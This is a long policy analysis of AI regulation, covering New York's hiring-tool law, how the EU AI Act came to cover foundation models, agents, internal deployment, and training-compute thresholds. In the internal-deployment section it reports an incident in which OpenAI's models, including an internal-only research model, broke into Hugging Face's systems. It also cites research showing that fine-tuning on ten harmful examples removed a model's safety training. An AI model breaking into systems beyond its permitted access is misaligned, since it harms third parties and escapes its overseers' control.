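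In December 2025 the state's chief auditor, the New York State Comptroller, published a review of Local Law 144 enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also made test complaints through the city's 311 telephone line, and 75% never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that staff told one caller to complain to the employer in question.

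All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits. The comparison is therefore good evidence of how carefully DCWP read documents, but almost no evidence about employers that had decided the law did not apply to them. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, a reply one would expect whether or not such non-compliance existed. It accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP declined to research why it received so few complaints or to create a process for finding violations without them.

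The failure went unnoticed until outsiders looked for it. The main change since then has been at the enforcement agency. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, reports that DCWP has more money, more staff, a new data-analysis division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. It advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), which orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect city employees, adopts the 2021 definition by reference. A better-funded agency can catch employers that misreport how they use a tool, but it can't act against one that truthfully gives the score slightly less weight than the recruiter's opinion.

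Wright and colleagues would close that loophole by tying the law to the tool's purpose. The law would then cover any system that turns job seekers' data into a simplified score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. That would work well for scoring software, but less well for systems that do not produce scores.

### Four systems under four definitions

Suppose a New York employer uses four systems in hiring, and lawmakers want to cover every tool that influences who gets an interview.

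- A logistic regression, a standard statistical method, learns from past hires and gives each CV a score. The score counts for half of the decision and a recruiter's rating for the other half.
- A rule-based planner assigns times to people the recruiter has already chosen, following rules that staff wrote.
- A 2022 chatbot writes a paragraph about each CV, and the recruiter reads these paragraphs instead of the CVs.
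- A 2026 agent receives the instruction to fill the vacancy, reads the applications and invites the people it selects.

Only the planner should fall outside the law. The table gives the most natural reading of each text, and a lawyer could argue the doubtful entries either way.

| System | EU proposal, 2021 | Article 3(1) with the guidelines | 15 U.S.C. 9401 | Local Law 144 with its rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
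| CV-scoring regression | Covered | Doubtful; under-inclusive if excluded | Covered | Not covered: under-inclusive |
| Rule-based planner | Covered: over-inclusive | Doubtful; over-inclusive if covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| 2022 chatbot | Covered | Covered | Doubtful; under-inclusive if excluded | Probably not covered: under-inclusive |
| 2026 agent | Probably covered | Covered | Probably covered | Probably covered if nobody else weighs in |

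The oldest EU text best covers the three tools that matter, but it also covers the planner. Article 3(1) clearly covers the newest systems, but covers the regression less clearly. The guidelines mention logistic regression among the established methods outside the definition, yet the European Commission's overview of the Act gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use.

Local Law 144 narrowly excludes the regression, which it would cover if the score counted for 51%. It probably excludes the chatbot too, because a paragraph of prose is not obviously a score, tag, ranking or recommendation, even if the recruiter reads nothing else. The drafters assumed that a tool would give a number to a person, who would then decide, but an agent that sends the invitations itself does not need to produce a number. The employer could argue that there was no "simplified output", although a regulator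 could reasonably answer that sorting people into invited and not invited is a classification.

### Broad definitions and narrow duties

One counterargument is that a broad definition does little harm if the duties are narrow. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the "vast majority" of AI systems face no regulatory requirements under the Act. A shop's sales forecasting tool, for example, might legally count as an AI system, but the shop would still have very little to do to comply.

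Illinois's amended Human Rights Act defines AI in nearly the same broad terms as the OECD. Since January 2026, it has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned uses that discriminate (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Unlike under New York's law, an employer cannot avoid these requirements by giving a score 50% of the weight instead of 51%. It is too early to know whether the Illinois law reduces discrimination.

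The reply fails when the duties are also broad. In October 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected that a new set of AI bills in New York City defined terms such as "AI model" and "chatbot" so broadly that they could cover routine software and productivity tools (Tomkowitz, 2026, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*). The Chamber has an interest in narrow laws, but its complaint is fair wherever a duty applies to everything the definition covers. Even the AI Act had one such duty as first enacted, since Article 4 required everyone who provided or professionally used an AI system to make sure their staff understood AI well enough.

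Narrow duties also need their own rules for when they apply, and those rules can go out of date even when the definition of AI does not. "Nudifier" apps, for example, met the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system from the day Article 3(1) took effect, but the Act's original bans did not cover them.

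## How the EU AI Act came to cover foundation models

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined AI broadly enough to include large language models, but it imposed almost no duties on their developers. Most duties applied to high-risk systems, and a system's risk class depended largely on its *intended purpose*. *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, describes this as the use the provider intends, as shown by the system's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. For example, the proposal classed a program for marking exams as high-risk, but not one for sorting holiday photos.

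Foundation models have no particular purpose of this kind. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, an early large language model, in June 2020, ten months before the proposal. Customers used it to write advertisements, answer support questions and summarise documents. If a customer had built a tool for marking exams on GPT-3, that customer would have been subject to all the high-risk duties under the proposal, including a duty to make sure the training data were representative, even though it had never seen the data. OpenAI, which had chosen the data, would have had no duties.

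### The Council's texts before ChatGPT

The presidency of the Council of the EU rotates among the member states every six months, and the country that holds it drafts the compromise texts. Slovenia circulated the first, the Council's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), on 29 November 2021. It drew on written comments from 18 member states, according to a Council progress report.

A new Article 52a dealt with "general purpose AI systems", such as those that recognise speech or answer questions. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the reasoning that such a system "should not be considered as having an intended purpose", so offering one would create no duties. Any company that put the system to a regulated use, or built it into a product with such a use, would become its legal provider and take on all of a provider's duties.

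Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* pointed out that this text left all general-purpose systems outside the law. The exemption probably changed little, since the 2021 proposal already had much the same effect. But an explicit exemption is easier to oppose than a gap readers have to infer.

France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed the exemption in May. The Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022) deleted Article 52a to better balance duties between companies that make general-purpose systems and companies that build on them. Its replacement, Articles 4a to 4c, covered any general-purpose system that someone might use as a high-risk system or as part of one. For these systems, every reference to "intended purpose" would mean "possible use".

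Developers would have had to manage risks, check their training data, write technical documentation and make the system accurate, robust and secure. They would also have had to give downstream companies the information they needed to comply. The French text left out the duties on record-keeping and human oversight, which depend more on the setting where the system is used.

It also had two large exceptions. Small and medium-sized companies (in EU law, those with fewer than 250 staff and limited revenue) were exempt, however capable their systems were. A developer of any size could also avoid the duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith and did not have "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". That condition could have mattered a great deal for a popular chatbot, whose developer almost certainly knows that some teachers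 will use it to mark essays. But a regulator would have had to show what the developer had reason to believe.

The Czech presidency then finished the Council's negotiating position, which ministers adopted on 6 December 2022. The position kept the French idea but gave the Commission 18 months from the law's entry into force to decide how the high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems. The Commission would set this out in *implementing acts*, detailed measures that it adopts under the supervision of a committee of member states. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reported that earlier Czech drafts already contained this provision, so it was not inspired by ChatGPT, which OpenAI released six days before the ministers' vote.

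### Parliament's article and the case for self-regulation

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. Its Article 28b applied to foundation models regardless of how they were used, whereas the Council's texts covered developers only because someone might use their systems for high-risk purposes.

Article 28b would have required developers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy before releasing a foundation model. They would also have had to involve independent experts, document the model and register it in an EU database. Developers of generative models would have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on. No developer could opt out, but because the article didn't divide models into tiers, a start-up releasing a modest model would have had much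 the same duties as the developer of GPT-4.

In a note for the final talks, the Council of the EU described its Article 4b and Parliament's Article 28b as two attempts to share responsibility more fairly along the value chain. The two sides still disagreed widely on how to do it. Before the fourth round of talks, in October 2023, the Council had only "potential landing zones" for foundation models and no draft wording. The tiered plan that emerged placed heavier duties on the most capable models.

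In November the French, German and Italian governments objected. In a joint paper, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation", under which developers would follow a code of conduct and publish model cards, standard documents describing what a model can do and where it fails. There would be no penalties at first. The three governments argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI and not in the technology itself, which was also the reasoning of the 2021 proposal. Commercial interests mattered too. Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, both young developers, had lobbied against strict duties for models.

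The argument has some force, because nobody can test a model in advance for every use people will find for it. But it holds only if the company choosing the use can control the risk. If a model has learned a bias from its training data, or will explain how to make a weapon, thousands of companies that build on it inherit the fault. Most of them can't fix it, since they can only send the model requests and read its replies.

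On 19 November the Commission circulated a compromise that kept the tiers and added codes of practice for models with systemic risk. A *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), dated 6 December, would have exempted most openly licensed models from all but a few of the law's duties. Parliament and Council, which had no wording at all about six weeks earlier, reached a deal on 8 December.

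### What Articles 51 to 56 do

The final Act regulates the model as well as the use. A company that sells exam-marking software must still meet the high-risk requirements, but the developer of the underlying model now has duties too, even if nobody builds anything high-risk with it. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model by its capabilities, regardless of its intended purpose. Such a model displays "significant generality" and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks.

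The Act regulates foundation models in two tiers. Article 53 requires all developers to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers are exempt from the documentation duties. Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk, open-source or not, to evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

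Under Article 51, a model belongs in the upper tier if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The annex presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

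The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that the bar for the capability test should rise as models improve. This keeps the upper tier from filling up with ordinary models, but a dangerous ability remains dangerous when other models overtake the one that has it. If a model can help an amateur make a pathogen in 2025, it can still do so in 2028, when its developer may be able to argue that it is no longer among the most advanced. The Commission could then try to keep it in the upper tier by designating it for its impact.

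Articles 51 to 56 are short and leave much of the detail to other documents. The Commission's guidelines explain whom the duties cover, and a code of practice under Article 56 explains how to meet them. Formal technical standards would give developers more legal certainty, but the Commission had not requested any for these models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's implementation timeline. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

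### The guidelines of July 2025

The Commission published its guidelines on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties took effect. Like the guidelines on the definition of AI, they are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The Commission first had to make "significant generality" something a company could check. It decided that listing capabilities was not feasible and used training compute instead. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its developer trained it with more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce text or speech, or generate images or video from a text prompt. The criterion is only indicative. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP is exempt because it does only one thing, and a model below the threshold is covered if it is unusually versatile.

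For many language models, developers can estimate training compute as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. The Commission tried this on real models without naming them. One had 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, just below the line. Another had only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10^23, just above it.

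A recital of the Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, uses a billion parameters as its benchmark. Using parameters alone would reverse the results for the two models. The Act was published in 2024, and a year later the benchmark was already a poor guide because some developers were training small models on enormous amounts of text.

The Commission could correct for this without a vote, and it could also easily change its own figure. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, records that the threshold rose from 10^22 to 10^23 between the spring consultation and July. The Commission explained that its smallest reference models had come from academic groups and other non-commercial researchers, whom the law was not aimed at. That reason is sensible, but the change took an unknown number of models out of the presumption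 in under three months, and a less sensible change could have gone through just as fast.

The guidelines also settle who is responsible when one company modifies another's model. The Commission treats the modifier as a new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the cutoff is 10^25 FLOP. If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold. A company that exceeds the cutoff when modifying an ordinary model must provide documentation only for the modification, but if the original is a systemic-risk model, the company takes on the full duties of the upper tier.

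The Commission admits that few modifications currently come near a third and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking".

### Reasoning models and modified models

The definition clearly covers reasoning models, since they are trained on broad data and perform many tasks. It is harder to decide when one counts as a new model, because developers usually make a reasoning model by training an existing model further. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its V3 model in December 2024 and made the reasoning model R1 from the same base a month later. The guidelines treat everything a developer derives from one large pre-training run, the main stage of training, as a single model. V3 and R1 therefore count as one model, although R1 is much better at mathematics.

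The Act's duty to assess systemic risks has the advantage of lasting for the model's whole life, so a developer that improves a model after release cannot avoid the duty by saying that the assessment is already complete.

Under the Act's transition rule, models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 do not have to comply until 2 August 2027. The European Commission accepts in its published FAQ that this period may still apply to a later release if it descends from an older pre-training run. DeepSeek's V3.1 came out in late August 2025 but started from V3, so it may well qualify. The Commission adds that telling whether a release is a new model may require non-public details of its training. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell which products the exemption covers, so until it expires, it is a likely place for the Act to fail quietly.

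The one-third rule assumes that a modification using little compute changes a model little, which is often wrong for safety. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) shows that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, got around the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Anyone who did this to a model today would use far less than a third of its original compute and would have no obligations as a provider.

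The Commission makes whoever modifies a model responsible for large modifications because the original developer cannot reasonably foresee their effects. This implies that the original developer should foresee the effects of small ones. That approach works when the developer controls access to the model and can block the change. But if the model is open-weight, anyone can download it, so the developer can assess the risk before release but can do very little about it afterwards.

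### Agents

The Act does not mention agents. The European Commission holds that they need no separate category, because an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, so the existing rules for both apply. A model's autonomy and use of tools can also help place it in the upper tier under Annex XIII. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and has sought outside help with testing their safety.

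Intended purpose matters again for agents, because the model chapter covers the model inside the agent, while the rules on high-risk uses cover the agent as a product. Mayer Brown reports that the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses. This is nearly the opposite of the 2021 Slovenian text, under which a system with no particular purpose would have carried no duties.

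An agent's provider can avoid this result by excluding high-risk uses in its documents, much as the French text would have allowed in 2022. If an employer then tells the agent to choose whom to interview, Article 25 can make the employer the legal provider of a high-risk system. The employer is better placed than the exam-marking company of 2021, because the model's developer must now supply documentation to those who build on the model. But the employer may not realise that typing an instruction has made it a provider. The problem is not yet urgent, because the high-risk rules for employment have been postponed to December 2027.

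Other rules have been easier to extend to agents. The Commission's final transparency guidelines, from July 2026, require providers to design an agent so that it discloses that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider is unsure whether the agent will interact with people, the agent must make this disclosure by default wherever such contact is reasonably likely.

Supervision was less clear, because the Act split it between national authorities and the Commission's AI Office, and many agents are made by the same company as their underlying model. The Commission proposed giving the AI Office oversight of systems built on general-purpose models. In April 2026 the Council of the EU (2026) was still seeking room to negotiate on this division of powers, among other points.

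### Models that never leave the developer

The Act's duties for models depend on "placing on the market", which normally means supplying the model to someone else. Developers increasingly use their strongest models in-house first, and some never sell them.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies cannot assume models they use only internally fall outside the Act. She starts from a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's own technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš considers the question of coverage especially important for AI that develops its own successors, because that work often happens entirely inside the company.

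The European Commission's guidelines treat internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. In its published answers, the Commission says this applies "at least" in those cases, which leaves room for others. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, identifies four possible ways the Act could cover internal deployment. One relies on the words "putting into service", which can cover a developer that makes a system available for its own use in the EU. The Act would then apply to the system, and arguably to the model inside it.

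On the contrary reading, which follows the ordinary meaning of the words, a company that runs its own model on its own servers has not supplied it to anyone. *AI Act Documents* reproduces recital 97, which says that the model duties should not apply to "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect anyone's rights. The Act also exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. On this reading, legislators meant to exempt research models that stay in the laboratory.

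Much depends on what "essential" means. If an unreleased model writes most of the code for the next commercial model, it is natural to call it essential to that product. A developer could reply that almost everything a company does contributes to its products, so the exemption would cover nothing. Andrš's side seems to have the better argument where the internal model does a large share of the development work, and the weaker one where researchers only run experiments on it.

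The condition about people's rights is less useful than it looks. A break-in at another company may well affect those rights, but the developer needed to assess the risk before it happened, while the model was still, as far as anyone knew, doing purely internal work. The Act's reporting rules may also fall short. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act, but that future ones may not be.

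The rule that one pre-training run makes one model could bring some internal models under the Act's duties. If an internal model comes from the same run as a product already on sale, the guidelines imply that it is the same model and that the duties already apply. This reasoning would not cover a model from a separate run, and only the developer knows which run an internal model came from.

### Did the Act adapt, or was it lucky?

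The Act arguably adapted to foundation models. The original proposal made no provision for them, but the final text devotes a chapter to them, and that chapter's main definition also covers the reasoning models and most of the agents that came later. However, this may have happened only because ChatGPT was released before legislators had finished.

The dates count against the second verdict in its simplest form, because the Act would probably have covered foundation models without ChatGPT, though much more weakly. France reversed the exemption in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT, and the Council would have taken some version of its text into the final talks anyway. But that text covered developers only through possible high-risk uses, let them opt out and left the content of their duties to later measures. Duties attached to the model itself first appeared after ChatGPT, in Parliament's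 position, and the upper tier came later still. In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann likewise credits models such as GPT-4 with making regulators rethink how they govern AI along the value chain.

It was also luck that the law was still under negotiation. Legislators reached a deal on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, 16 months after the Commission proposed it. At that pace, they would have agreed on the AI Act in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released.

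Lawmakers could have amended the Act later to add duties for the most powerful developers, but this would have been harder than passing the 2026 amendments. Those took less than a year from proposal to publication, but they mostly postponed or lightened duties, and few people were prepared to defend the nudifier apps they newly banned. France, Germany and Italy opposed duties for the most powerful developers in 2023, when failure to agree could have left the EU with no AI Act at all, whereas failure to agree on an amendment would only have left the existing text in place.

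The Commission can now update some of the chapter without new legislation. It can change the compute threshold and the Annex XIII criteria by delegated act and rewrite its guidelines at any time, but it cannot change the meaning of "placing on the market" or "intended purpose", the two terms that are hardest to apply to internal models and agents.

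## Training-compute thresholds and how they age

The EU AI Act places general-purpose models in its upper tier mainly by training compute, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. American rules have used 10^26. A developer adds up the operations used to train a model, and extra duties apply if the total exceeds the threshold. Lawmakers use training compute to estimate which models might be dangerous, because nobody can measure that directly before a model exists.

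### Why lawmakers count operations

A developer can estimate training compute from the size of the model and its training data, as the European Commission does, or from the hardware used. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the time they run. For example, 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, perform about 6 × 10^25 operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, reports that the two methods typically agree to within a factor of two.

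The study gives four reasons for basing thresholds on compute. More compute has generally produced more capable models. Developers can calculate how much they will use before training starts. Outsiders, such as the cloud companies that rent out chips, could check the amount without seeing the model. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares small companies. Other measures lack at least one of these advantages. For example, no one can test a model for dangerous abilities until it is finished, or count its users until it is released.

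*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical way to verify the figures developers report.

### The American and European figures

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before xAI released Grok-3, the first model known to exceed 10^26 operations, according to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI. Companies also had to report planned training, however, so the main threshold could have applied before any such model was released.

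California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, regulates the most advanced models and also sets its threshold at 10^26. It counts compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, and reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) had advised the state to make sure it could update the thresholds and, if necessary, replace the metric. SB 53 partly follows this advice by requiring a state department to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

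The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in the upper tier, though its developer can try to rebut that presumption. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that compute alone triggers the presumption, even though only one of the criteria for designating other models concerns compute.

### Two errors that grow together

Suppose lawmakers set a threshold of T operations, and better algorithms and data then cut the compute needed for any given capability by a factor of a each year. A capability that needed T operations at the start needs T/a after one year, T/a² after two, and after t years

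T / a^t

Models with that capability can then slip below the line, which is under-inclusion.

Meanwhile, developers spend more on training. If the size of the largest training run starts at k times the threshold and grows by a factor of g each year, it reaches k × g^t times the threshold after t years. Less advanced models also use more compute over time, so more of them cross a threshold that lawmakers set for the leading models. If the rule is meant only for the most advanced models, it becomes over-inclusive.

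*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) is the usual source for *a*. It found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which makes *a* roughly 3. The uncertainty is large, with a range of five to fourteen months that puts *a* between 1.8 and 5.3, and the data predate reasoning models. Epoch AI uses 4.6 for *g*.

EU negotiators agreed on the 10^25 FLOP threshold in December 2023, when the largest known training run was Google's Gemini Ultra, at an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The table projects both trends from there.

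| End of | Compute needed to match a 10^25 FLOP model of 2023 | Largest run, if the trend holds | Largest run as a multiple of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 5 |
| 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^26 | 23 |
| 2026 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.9 × 10^27 | about 490 |
| 2028 | 4.1 × 10^22 | 1.0 × 10^29 | about 10,000 |

On these assumptions, a developer at the end of 2026 needs a twenty-seventh of the compute to match a model that was exactly at the threshold in 2023. By the end of 2028, the compute needed falls below 10^23, the level at which the Commission normally starts to treat a model as general-purpose. Neither trend is certain to last. Erben and colleagues note that measuring efficiency gains at the largest scale is prohibitively expensive, and training runs could stop growing if investors lose patience.

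The two errors call for opposite corrections. By the end of 2026, the EU would have had to cut its threshold to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP to keep covering a fixed level of capability, but raise it to 9.7 × 10^26 FLOP, about 2,600 times as much, to keep it at a fifth of the largest training run. A regulator therefore has to decide what the threshold is for before choosing a number.

Erben and colleagues would use a training-compute threshold to find the ten to twenty most advanced models. They argue that lowering the threshold to track a fixed capability would cover large numbers of older models, and that society may adapt to what those models can do. This seems reasonable for a regulator that wants early warning of new dangers. It is less reassuring if the danger comes from an ability that has become cheap, because many more people can then build models with that ability.

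The first error has already occurred with DeepSeek's models. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the Commission's formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was released seven months earlier. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

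Specialised models can also fall well below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate ESM3, a protein model trained with 10^24 FLOP, as a model with systemic risk. Biden's separate threshold for models trained on biological data was 10^23 FLOP, which would have covered ESM3.

### How many models cross the line

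*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (median; 90% interval 103 to 306), and that 81 will exceed 10^26 FLOP (median; 90% interval 45 to 148).

They began with all the compute that companies will use for AI and worked down to individual models:

1. Total AI compute grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of 6.3, from past training runs, and 3.4, from a separate analysis of chip supply and spending, with the second counting three times as much.
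2. Training of publicly released models takes 40% of that compute in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after.
3. Developers divide it between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.
4. The largest model takes between 5% and 50% of the year's training compute. The simulation then draws models at random from each size band until that band's compute runs out.

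The last assumption matters a great deal. If the largest run takes half the year's training compute, at most two developers can complete one that size, but if it takes 5%, up to twenty can.

The forecast may be higher or lower than the number of models the AI Act will regulate. It includes some models that developers will never sell in Europe, but it excludes modified versions, and the underlying data leave out many lesser-known models.

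Epoch AI's list, whose newest entries date from mid-2025, includes 33 publicly disclosed models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might have been. Developers would have to release nearly 40 such models a year to get from 33 to Kumar and Manning's median. That pace is plausible if training runs keep growing.

The 22 doubtful cases show how hard it is for outsiders to apply the rule. Developers often don't publish their training compute, so Epoch AI infers much of it from test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, whose compute is known to be 7.9 × 10^24, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25. An outsider relying on that estimate would have placed the model above the threshold and wrongly accused Alibaba of failing to meet its obligations.

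Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, would help for only a few years. Epoch AI forecast in May 2025 that about 30 models would exceed that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

The Commission's evaluation unit, which has to examine all these models, had 36 staff when the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That is about one person for each model on Epoch AI's list, but at Kumar and Manning's median each person would have four or five. Over-inclusion is usually easy to notice, but here it could also cause a quiet failure, because an overloaded unit may spend less time on the few models that matter even while every model stays properly registered.

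### Why compute predicts less than it did

Recital 111 of the EU AI Act says thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Since legislators wrote that, three techniques have made training compute a weaker predictor.

The first is inference compute, which can make a model more capable without adding to its training total. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold regimes and finds that none attaches an obligation to inference. Such an obligation would be difficult to write because a developer does not know at release how long each customer will let the model run.

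In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Recital 111 counts the compute used to generate those outputs but does not mention the compute used to train the larger model. Suppose the larger model uses 200 billion parameters for each token. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so generating 5 trillion tokens of training text takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on that text takes another 0.9 × 10^24. The small model's total is 2.9 × 10^24, well below the EU threshold, even if training the larger model took a hundred times as much.

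The third is reinforcement learning, in which the developer gives a model problems to attempt and adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek reported that turning V3 into the reasoning model R1 cost about $294,000, compared with roughly $5.6 million for V3. Counting that extra training, as SB 53 does, would barely have changed the compute total, even though R1 was much better at mathematics than V3.

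Erben and colleagues write that it "would invalidate compute-based governance entirely" if developers mostly improved old base models with later training that uses little compute, though they saw no sign of this in 2025. A few months afterwards, Bengio and colleagues reported that larger initial training runs still produce better models, despite the shift towards later training and inference compute. Compute therefore still tracks capability, but less closely than before.

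### A filter or a measure of risk

Sara Hooker, who then led research at the AI developer Cohere, made the best-known case against these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so the thresholds governments had adopted were likely to fail. In one of her examples, Meta's Llama-3 8B (2024) outperformed the far larger Falcon 180B (2023) with about a fifth of the training compute. She preferred thresholds that move as models change, combined with an index of several risk measures.

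Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. They defend it as an initial filter, which tells a regulator which models to look at. Evaluations and risk assessments should then decide what the developer has to do. (Heim is also one of the authors of the study by Erben and colleagues, so the two do not count as independent support.)

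The two sides are closer than the titles suggest, since Hooker mainly attacks using compute to measure risk, which Heim and Koessler don't recommend. They still disagree about the filter's mistakes. When the filter catches a harmless model, the evaluation that follows can correct the error, though this takes some time and money. No evaluation follows if the filter misses a dangerous model, so the regulator may never learn of the mistake.

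The filter defence therefore works much better against over-inclusion than against under-inclusion. To answer Hooker fully, a regime needs another way to cover models below the compute threshold. The EU has one, because the Commission can designate such models. Under SB 53, a model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is.

### How the EU figure stayed the same

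Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the EU threshold "when necessary" for the figure to reflect the state of the art. The word "shall" makes this a duty, but "when necessary" leaves the Commission to judge when it must act.

The article also supports both lowering and raising the threshold. Algorithmic improvements, which it lists as a reason for an update, would justify a lower figure for a given capability. But a threshold that reflects "the state of the art" should rise with the largest models.

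Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) reported for the regulatory news service MLex, in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*, that France wanted the threshold updated by 2 August 2025, when the duties would start to apply. By July, Germany had joined France in asking for a higher figure to ease the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission was then planning to tell member states in September what it intended to do about the threshold. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, was among the experts who supported a revision.

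In October 2025 the Commission's research centre published a study in which Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10^26 and reviews twice a year. The study does not bind the Commission and, according to its disclaimer, does not represent the Commission's position.

The Commission then put a review of the compute threshold on its internal list of priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But it moved the criteria for designating systemic-risk models down the list, as Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*.

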